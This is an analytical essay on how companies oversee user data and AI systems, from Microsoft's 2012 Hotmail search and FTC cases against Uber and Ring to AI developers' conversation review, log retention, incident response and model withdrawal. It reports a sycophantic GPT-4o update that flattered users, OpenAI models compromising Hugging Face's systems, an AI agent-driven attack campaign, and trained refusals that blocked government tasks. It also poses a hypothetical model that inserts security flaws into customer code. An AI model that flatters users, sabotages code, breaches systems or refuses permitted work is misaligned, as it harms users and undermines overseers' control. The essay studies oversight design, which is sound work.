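The EFF's argument assumes that the police would have taken the case. Kibkalo was in Lebanon, the blogger was French, and an FBI office with more urgent work might have taken months to act on a software leak. Microsoft could reasonably have worried that the code would spread in the meantime. But waiting would probably have harmed mainly Microsoft, so delay is a weaker excuse than it would be if lives were at risk.

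The EFF also objected that a reviewer paid by Microsoft could not be neutral, and it mocked the scheme as "Warrants for Windows". Calling the reviewer an employee was a little unfair, because Microsoft had promised an outside lawyer who was a former judge, and someone with a reputation to protect has some reason to refuse a bad request. But Microsoft would choose the lawyer and could choose a more agreeable one next time. Microsoft didn't promise a fixed term or a fee unrelated to the number of requests, which would have reduced the problem.

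Even with a neutral reviewer, a Hotmail user might never learn of a search, and so could not challenge it the way a defendant can challenge a warrant. The EFF added that a suspect would lack the usual constitutional protections during an internal investigation, and that the FBI would get involved only after Microsoft had collected all the evidence.

### When calling the police does not help

On March 28, 2014, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, announced that the company would no longer inspect a customer's private content itself when it received information that someone was using its services to traffic in property stolen from Microsoft. It would instead refer the matter to law enforcement if further action was necessary. Smith still considered the 2012 search lawful. But Microsoft had been urging governments to use formal legal processes for surveillance, and he thought it should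 apply a similar principle to its own investigations.

Smith also promised to put the rule in the terms of service, so that it would bind the company. AKSARBENT's *Microsoft's new Terms of Service* (2014) quotes a *Seattle Times* report that the privacy statement for Outlook.com and OneDrive contained the rule by June. Publishing the rule there made the promise harder to break quietly, although companies can amend their terms.

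The EFF (2014) praised the change but thought the underlying problem was common in the industry. Google's general counsel had recently denied searching a journalist's Gmail account to find a leaker, but said that Gmail's terms "might legally permit such access".

Microsoft's new rule covered only theft from Microsoft. Smith did not settle how to balance privacy against protecting people and the security of online services. He proposed that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, bring interested parties together to discuss it. The announcement did not mention the former judge, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still intended to use one for other kinds of search.

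An AI developer's oversight staff will often work in the area that Smith left open. Suppose a deployed model starts putting security flaws into the code it writes for customers. There may have been no crime, so the police may have no grounds for a warrant, and they would probably not know what to look for. Microsoft's first policy would not have allowed a search either, because it required evidence of a crime. Yet somebody may need to read conversations to find out how often the model does this and what triggers it.

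Microsoft was the victim of the leak and had a strong reason to search, whereas a developer whose own product is at fault may prefer not to know what is in the logs. If a reviewer can only approve or refuse search requests, the company can avoid an investigation by never making one. This is a reason to let the oversight function start an investigation without the product line's agreement.

Referral to the police works better when the developer is the victim. For example, if a developer suspects a customer of using stolen passwords to reach its model weights, the police have a possible crime to investigate, and the developer has the same conflict of interest that Microsoft had. The developer could still block the account while it waited for the police.

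### Uber's monitoring and Ring's videos

Microsoft's investigators needed approval before they searched customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought cases against two companies over much weaker controls on what employees could see.

In November 2014, journalists reported that an Uber executive had suggested looking into the personal lives of reporters who criticised the company. They also reported that Uber had an internal tracking tool, called "God View", that displayed riders' personal information. Uber responded that it strictly prohibited employees from looking at riders' or drivers' data except for a limited set of legitimate business purposes, and that data security specialists closely and continually monitored access.

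According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Uber built an automated monitoring system that December but did not design or staff it to keep up with thousands of workers. Uber stopped using the system around August 2015, and from then until May 2016 it was slow to follow up on automated alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of high-profile insiders, such as its own executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.

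In August 2017, Uber agreed to a settlement with the FTC that would require regular independent audits (FTC, 2017). The agency later replaced it with a broader one because Uber had suffered a second data breach and failed to disclose it for more than a year. The FTC gave the new settlement final approval in October 2018. Uber neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Uber from misrepresenting how it monitors internal access to personal information. Uber must also maintain a written privacy programme, report certain data breaches to the FTC, and obtain an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. An FTC official must approve the assessors.

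The FTC's order doesn't specify how Uber should monitor its staff. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, asked the FTC to require an automated system for reporting improper access. The FTC declined in its letters on *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc* (2018), explaining that the order was meant to address deceptive statements. But it warned that Uber could face substantial penalties if the company failed to take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse.

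An AI developer that publishes exact rules on who may read conversations can face legal action for breaking them, which gives companies a reason to promise less or word their rules vaguely. Vague rules do not fully protect a company, however, because the FTC can also act against unfair practices, as it did in its case against Ring.

Ring sells home security cameras, which customers often put in bedrooms and use as baby monitors. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos. Between June and August 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring had no technical means of detecting this. When a colleague reported the employee, the colleague's supervisor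 first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the employee was watching only "pretty girls".

Ring's handbook already prohibited the misuse of data, and employees had signed an agreement that did the same. But unrestricted viewing was so ordinary that the supervisor could not easily tell misuse from work. If employees had needed to record a reason for each viewing, the supervisor would have had something to check. Ring dismissed the employee and later narrowed access in stages. It does not know how many similar cases it missed, because it did not monitor access properly before February 2019.

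Ring also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), which a federal judge signed on June 16, required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete certain recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed for research. Ring also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed from those recordings, unless doing so was technically infeasible.

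The order is much more specific than Uber's about staff access. For 20 years, Ring must prohibit people from reviewing customers' private recordings except for these purposes:

- to comply with the law or a legal demand
- to investigate suspected or actual illegal activity
- to establish, exercise or defend Ring's legal rights
- to prevent physical or other harm, or financial loss
- another purpose to which the customer has expressly consented, which takes more than accepting general terms of use

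Reviewers must attest that they will watch recordings only for the purpose Ring has specified. Ring must limit access to what each person's job requires, log all access, and check at least once a year that each person still needs it. Outside assessors approved by the FTC examine the programme after the first year and then every two years. They may not rely mainly on assurances from Ring's managers.

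These rules should make it much harder for an engineer to spend an hour a day watching strangers' bedrooms unnoticed. They would do less to stop a search like Microsoft's, because the order permits access for investigating illegal activity and defending legal rights. The order does not require a second person to approve each viewing, so an AI developer that copied it would give its reviewers standing access, with good records that could be checked later. But the order also permits access to prevent harm, which is broad enough to cover investigating a misbehaving model. Neither of Microsoft's policies provided for such an investigation.

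## Inspecting logs and user conversations

Software does most of the inspection at AI developers. It scans conversations as they happen, and employees usually read only the few it flags. A rule about which employees may read conversations therefore does not govern most inspection unless it also covers what the software looks for and what happens after a conversation is flagged.

### From automated scan to police referral

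OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems check for signs that a ChatGPT user is breaking the rules. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, and tools that compare files with digital fingerprints of known harmful material.

If the software flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads it, considers the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and then dismisses the flag, finds a breach of the rules or passes the case on for closer review. When OpenAI decides an offence merits a ban, it aims to cut the user off immediately and may close the user's other accounts, though users can appeal.

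Staff investigate a few cases in more detail, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Under a policy in effect since January 2026, it can also answer a government request without legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

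A user probably won't notice a scan, but a referral could bring armed police to their door, so it would make sense to require better evidence and a more independent decision-maker as the consequences grow. OpenAI's process does part of this by applying structured criteria and consulting mental health experts in the most serious cases. But OpenAI doesn't mention anyone approving a reviewer's decision to open a flagged conversation, so the flag alone seems to authorise it.

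The reviewer can also move from one flagged message to much of what the user has written, apparently without further approval. Justice Jackson objected to a similar expansion in *Chatrie*. But reading further can help the user, for example by showing that a description of a shooting comes from a novel.

### Anthropic's access rules

Anthropic's employees can't read conversations by default. On consumer plans, they can do so to enforce the company's usage policy, or if the user agreed to share the conversation when giving feedback. For businesses using its most capable models, approved reviewers open retained conversations through what Anthropic calls a "controlled access path". Anthropic gives an automated flag as one example of a trigger for review but doesn't list the others.

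Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that sends some business customers a record whenever an Anthropic employee has viewed one of their prompts or responses. The record includes the time, the message's ID, the employee's team and a reason code, but not the employee's name. The reason codes come from a closed list, although Anthropic can add to it by updating the page.

| Reason code | When Anthropic uses it |
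|---|---|
| Safety review | Viewing content in a usage-policy or safety investigation |
| Incident response | Viewing content while investigating an incident that affects the customer |
| Policy violation investigation | Preserving content during an investigation by the trust and safety team |
| Child safety report | Preserving content as evidence for such a report |

Anthropic delivers each record within two business days and warns customers not to rely on the service for real-time alerts. It is also testing a signed log that lets customers check for themselves that nobody has altered the records.

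The service doesn't cover consumer plans, Claude for Work, or the Claude Enterprise accounts that businesses buy for their staff. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version have to rely on the cloud company's own controls. On Anthropic's own API, the service excludes uploaded files and batches of requests. Automated scans produce no access record, so an empty feed means only that no employee has looked.

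Anthropic acknowledges the service's main limit, which is that it "records access; it does not grant or restrict it". Employees may read a customer's content for the same purposes whether or not the customer has the service. Anthropic also promises that employees view content only under a published reason code, but this restricts them little, because "safety review" would fit almost any conversation that a reviewer had cause to open.

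A reason code is much less specific than courts require a warrant to be. It gives the general purpose of a search but not the suspected breach, the accounts a reviewer may open or the date by which the review must end. The record as a whole is more precise because it identifies each message the employee viewed, but it provides that detail only afterwards, like the list that officers leave behind after a search. Such a list would not have made the warrant in *Groh v. Ramirez* valid, because that warrant set no limits beforehand.

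A record of each viewing, shown to the customer afterwards, can still discourage employees from opening conversations out of curiosity. But the customer will find it harder to tell whether a particular viewing was justified, because the customer never sees what the reviewer suspected beforehand. In the Deutsche Bahn case, the EU's Court of Justice could tell that the Commission had gone beyond the subject of its inspection because the Commission had put that subject in writing first.

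A customer who receives records without reviewers' names also can't tell whether ten viewings were by ten reviewers or by one prying employee, like the one at Ring. Anthropic could presumably tell from its internal log, but only if somebody there checks it.

Prior approval would address some of these problems. The reviewer could write down what they suspect and which conversations they need, and a second person could approve or refuse the request before anyone read the conversations. This would be easy for a single request, but a large developer might have to handle thousands a day.

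### How much prior approval can a developer manage?

Authorising each human review separately can become impractical at scale. Suppose a hypothetical developer handles 100 million conversations a day, its software flags 0.01% of them, and each review takes ten minutes to authorise. Authorising the 10,000 daily reviews would take about 1,667 hours, which is a full day's work for about 208 people. If they worked five days a week and the system ran for seven, the developer would need about 292 people, in addition to the reviewers who read the conversations.

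A company with that many users could probably afford 208 approvers, but they might not be much use. Each would decide 48 requests a day, nearly all of them routine, and would be tempted to skim. Utah's judges spent a median of three minutes on each warrant application, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues. At that speed the company would need only 63 approvers, but they might approve requests without really reviewing them.

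Approving every automated scan would be impractical. At ten minutes per approval, 100 million scans would require more than two million approvers. It would also be self-defeating, because approvers would have to learn something about each conversation to decide whether software could scan it.

Approval is much more practical near the end of the process. If reviewers pass on 1% of flagged conversations for detailed investigation, there are 100 cases a day to authorise. Two people could handle that workload at ten minutes per case, or 13 people at an hour per case.

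How many conversations people read also depends on how sensitive the software is. If an engineer raises the share it flags from 0.01% to 0.02%, reviewers read another 10,000 conversations a day. That adjustment affects more people than any individual review, so it may be the best thing to authorise in writing. Someone other than the reviewers could approve which kinds of harm the software looks for and what share of conversations it may flag, and check a sample of the false alarms. Reviewers could then open any conversation flagged under those rules. *Camara* allowed something similar for housing inspectors.

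Case-by-case approval would still suit unusual inspections, such as searching for a user by name or reading an account that no software had flagged. These should be rare, and they are the easiest to abuse because the employee chooses the target.

### The dispute over retention

Some business customers avoided questions about who could read their logs by arranging for the developer not to keep any. Under this arrangement, called zero data retention, the developer processes a prompt, returns the answer and normally stores neither. However, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still allows the company to keep flagged content for up to two years.

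On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its "Mythos-class" models, which include Claude Fable 5, and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept those conversations. The company wanted to detect repeated attempts to get a forbidden request through, as well as campaigns such as state-sponsored espionage.

OpenAI agreed that misuse can be spread across conversations. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that a user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic later described a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session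 to the next.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that its data retention requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Many firms in regulated industries would have had to notify their clients and rewrite contracts before letting Anthropic hold their data.

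On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative for those firms called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversation, even after it is flagged. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company gave few details, including on how it would handle false alarms.

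Less than two weeks later, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the scheme that lets businesses keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. For customers who join, the scheme mostly changes who holds the data, although Willing's headline described it as dropping the retention requirement. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported in November that these customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days.

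It is unclear whether 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted that Anthropic had argued only for storage over "a meaningful period of time" and had not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic its software analyses. An attacker might escape detection by working slowly enough.

Anthropic opened a public beta of its system to eligible customers on November 23. It works on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft's. OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical paper in September, but does not appear to have announced that it did either. According to Metz, OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is also testing a method that would hide these customers' content from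 OpenAI even while its technology processes that content.

### When the customer does the inspecting

In Anthropic's beta, software periodically scans the stored records. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that if the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the category of harm and identifies the flagged transcripts but contains none of their text. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but can't see the conversations. The customer decides whether anyone reads its data, whereas under Access Transparency it might learn two days later that an outsider had read it.

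Warning the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's password, because the customer is the victim and wants to find out what happened. It works less well if the customer is the suspect, because a company that used Claude to break into a competitor's network would receive the warning about its own attack and could tell Anthropic that nothing was wrong.

The developers keep some power over such a customer. OpenAI can use the signal it receives to decide whether to act against an account, and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. However, the developers may have to decide without reading the evidence. A customer who thinks the software made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI, but may have to share some of the confidential material it wanted to protect.

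Customer control could also make it harder for a developer to investigate its own model, for example if the model started putting security flaws into customers' code. Each customer can read only its own transcripts. The developer's oversight staff can count the alerts, but they can't compare conversations from different customers to find out what triggers the fault. Anthropic designed the system to catch agents that act beyond their users' intentions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). But before the developer could fix the fault, the customer's staff would have to recognise it and describe it to engineers who had never seen it.

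A customer's security team is independent of the developer's product line, unlike many of the developer's own reviewers. But it isn't independent of its own employer, and it may not have time for the work. Help Net Security writes that the customer must now staff the alert queue. A bank can probably do that, but a small firm might leave the alerts unread.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Neither system covers consumer accounts, so OpenAI's own staff decide what to do when the software flags one. In June 2025, it flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated how to respond, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police.

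The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, and a spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the threshold (a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others) for a referral.

The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she and ChatGPT repeatedly discussed building and using firearms over the following months. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

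Sixteen days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer the account to the police under the new criteria.

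OpenAI announced the change after the shooting but may have made at least part of it earlier. O'Leary wrote that the company had started working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", but did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before February 10, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have referred the case to the police, and did not apply it to an account it had already closed.

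British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but its leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to the company.

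On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs with narrow redactions. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. Her finding leaves open Pfefferkorn's argument that the act does apply. If the act doesn't apply, users will depend even more on the developer's rules about who can see their conversations.

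### Would independence or a written standard have helped?

An independent decision-maker might have called the police where OpenAI did not. OpenAI's leaders run a business that depends on people confiding in ChatGPT, and users may confide less if they think the company will report them. OpenAI said it considers privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Those are respectable reasons, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI decided for commercial reasons instead. Still, the decision would be easier to trust if somebody outside management had made it.

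However, that person would have had to apply the same threshold. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* summarised earlier reporting by Mother Jones that the banned account had discussed an attack on a famous real shopping mall. An impartial reader could have found that alarming and still concluded that nothing showed an attack was imminent.

OpenAI already had a standard, but it required reviewers to judge whether violence was imminent, which they could hardly do from a conversation. They could not see whether the user had a gun. The Wall Street Journal reported that the local police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A better standard might have had reviewers consider whether the police were likely to have information that would make the messages more worrying. We can't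 know whether the police would have acted on a referral, but they were in a better position than OpenAI to judge the risk.

A lower threshold will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. To judge whether the new rule is better, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI closed in 2025 without violence following. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show this, because it drew attention only after the violence.

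A rule for handling disagreement might have made more difference than either reform. If employees who wanted to call the police could have taken the case to someone outside management, with written reasons from both sides, the leaders' refusal would not have been final. OpenAI could also require staff to reopen the most serious closed cases whenever it changes its criteria. Both duties should take little time, since few flagged accounts are likely to divide a dozen employees.

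British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Companies could then no longer choose their own standard, but their employees would still have to decide whether a particular conversation met the national threshold.

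## Restricting or withdrawing a system that people are using

A mistaken restriction can interrupt the work of one person or of hundreds of millions. The table lists five kinds of restriction, from narrowest to widest. The times are rough estimates because they depend on how a developer has built its service.

| Restriction | Who a mistake harms | How quickly the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
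| Blocking an account | The account holder, and colleagues who share the account | Minutes, but only after an appeal that may take days |
| Tightening a classifier | Users whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones | Minutes or hours, once somebody notices the mistake |
| Removing a feature | Everyone who relies on it, including customers who built products on it | Hours or days |
| Returning to an older model | All users of the newer model, who lose its improvements | About a day |
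| Withdrawing a model | All its users, and people who depend on their work | Days, and some customers may never come back |

The number of people a restriction affects is a poor guide to how badly it hurts each of them. Someone banned by mistake can lose all their work on the service, while many users might not notice a return to last month's model.

A classifier's mistakes are hard to find because they are scattered among many users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the Astra model's release that extra safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer networks. If the monitoring software pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers whose own software calls the model, the task stops.

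Software imposes many narrow restrictions within seconds. Wider restrictions are rarer and more disruptive, and a person usually has to decide on them.

### Who may pause a model?

Developers have published more about who approves a model's release than about who can stop it afterwards. Anthropic's Risk Reports, OpenAI's board committee and the European Commission's power to request a withdrawal suit decisions that can be scheduled, but none of them establishes whom an engineer should call if a model starts misbehaving outside working hours.

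Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, searched public documents for who holds the power to restrict or withdraw a deployed system. They described a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write and run code, basing the description on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and legislation. They then applied three methods that engineers use to find hazards in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

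Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks whether a plan specifies who takes each action and what information they will have. Carlucci and colleagues first recorded what the frameworks and laws specified, noting each gap without guessing how to fill it. They then compared the results with other evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts. In the first step alone, they found about 50 points where the plan might be incomplete or inconsistent.

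The documents mentioned a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, but not who held it. No named role could reduce a model's use, although one could expand it by allowing temporary deployment before an audit.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned the job privately. The developer they describe is also a composite, so the study doesn't show that any particular company has this gap, and other analysts might find different gaps in the same documents. Still, if outsiders can't identify who can stop a model, they can't check whether that person is independent of the product line.

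Carlucci and colleagues used another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, to examine how a valid order could fail. An order to shut down an agent might come too late because the company's approval procedure is slow, or because the warning is still in a queue. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* gives figures for these queues. OpenAI's software reviews almost all internal coding traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes, and people at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries a week. Faster approval would not shorten the wait before someone reads a warning.

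OpenAI has published only an outline of its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may learn of a possible incident from its monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate the cause and contain the problem if necessary. Afterwards, the company determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities, and it may hold a retrospective.

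OpenAI mentioned escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across several departments in a description published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Somebody at OpenAI is therefore probably available outside working hours. The public descriptions don't show whether that person can withdraw a model alone or has to ask an executive responsible for the product.

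In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI published a rule for pausing its own training and testing. Monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so a model might run for about an hour after the software first detects the problem.

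The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which helps when people are tired and the evidence is unclear. But it assigns the duty to three teams, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if they disagree. The company has not announced an equivalent rule for withdrawing a model from customers.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

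Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). However, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on the testers' reports alone, but released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

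OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Users' approval was also a poor safeguard because it may have contributed to the problem. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right.

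A separate team with the power to block the release might have prevented the episode. But it would have had to act on a vague impression that contradicted every measurement, and a team that did so regularly would also block good updates. Whether the testers deserved a veto depends on how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good, but it did not say who would make that decision.

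OpenAI monitored early use for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI used a quick partial fix while it prepared a more complete one, which seems sensible. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone was waiting for permission. Most of the delay came from working out that there was a problem, so a faster approval process would have made little difference.

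Returning to the old version was also fairly safe. If OpenAI had been wrong to withdraw the update, users would have spent a few days with the model they had been using the week before. A developer could reasonably let an on-call employee order a return to an older model, but require someone more senior to decide whether to withdraw a model that has no replacement.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

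OpenAI restricted its Astra model before any customer had it. On August 6, 2026, the company concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI considers a model Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

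Astra was then an "upcoming model" that OpenAI was training and testing. The announcement does not make clear whether employees were also using it for everyday work. OpenAI therefore lost research time to the pause without interrupting anyone outside the company, apart from delaying a product they might have wanted.

OpenAI had already imposed a broader pause after its models compromised Hugging Face's systems. It stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

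OpenAI acted first and reviewed later. It stopped a whole class of activity because it didn't yet know which parts were dangerous, and narrowed the restriction as it found out. Its later suspicion about Astra also proved correct, since by September 1 it had concluded that the model was Critical. But most of the people who lost access were OpenAI's own researchers, who could talk to the people reviewing their work. A hospital or bank that lost a model without warning would have much less influence over when it got the model back.

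### Could a developer switch off a customer's model?

The US Defense Department has argued that Anthropic might disable or alter an AI model that the armed forces depend on. In negotiations over the department's use of Claude, the department wanted to allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain.

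In a court filing in March, the department warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

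Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the military's classified networks, Newsday reported. No one challenged the evidence on this point in a separate case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic hands over a finished model, which does not change by itself. The company can't see the military's prompts or shut the model down. It can offer a new version only as a complete replacement, which the military and its cloud providers test before use.

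Claude's commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The version for national security users has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't affect what the model does. The department's fear would therefore have made more sense if it had been using the commercial version.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government had largely backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

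A federal appeals court in Washington took a different view on September 25, in a case under another statute. It voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

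According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this training counted as "manipulating" the product under the statute, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

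On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The appeals court's worry about trained refusals is harder to answer than the fear of a remote switch, because a customer can test for a refusal in advance but may not think of the situation that triggers it. According to the Californian ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found in 2025 that its commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A missile defence crew can't wait for a fix the way a public health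 agency usually can.

Keeping the developer out also prevents it from withdrawing a dangerous model itself. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a model on a classified network, its staff could only warn the department. A contract could address this by letting the customer switch off the model and requiring the developer to report faults promptly. For ordinary customers, whose models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, the contract could instead state who may order a withdrawal, for what reasons and with how much notice.

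### The argument for acting first

The two courts also disagreed about whether the government should have heard Anthropic's side before acting. Judge Lin held that it should have, because the government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping that step. The appeals court held that it was enough for the department to promptly explain its decision and let the company contest it. The department had cited an urgent national security interest, yet it allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

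AI developers face a similar choice, although the constitutional rule does not apply to them. They have to weigh the harm that may occur during a review against the losses from restricting a system by mistake. The expected harm from waiting is the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm per hour and the length of the review in hours. The developer should compare this with the expected losses from the mistaken restrictions that the review would have prevented.

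Suppose an oversight team receives a warning that an AI coding agent has started putting security flaws into customers' software. The warning has a 20% chance of being correct, and if it is, the agent causes $500,000 of harm an hour. A proper review takes six hours. If the team waits for the review, the expected harm is 0.2 × $500,000 × 6, or $600,000.

If the team withdraws the agent immediately, there is an 80% chance that the withdrawal is a mistake. Suppose a mistaken withdrawal costs $50,000 an hour during the six-hour review, plus $100,000 in lasting damage from customers who leave. The expected cost is 0.8 × ($50,000 × 6 + $100,000), or $320,000. This is $280,000 less than the expected cost of waiting for the review, so withdrawing the agent first is better even though the warning is probably false.

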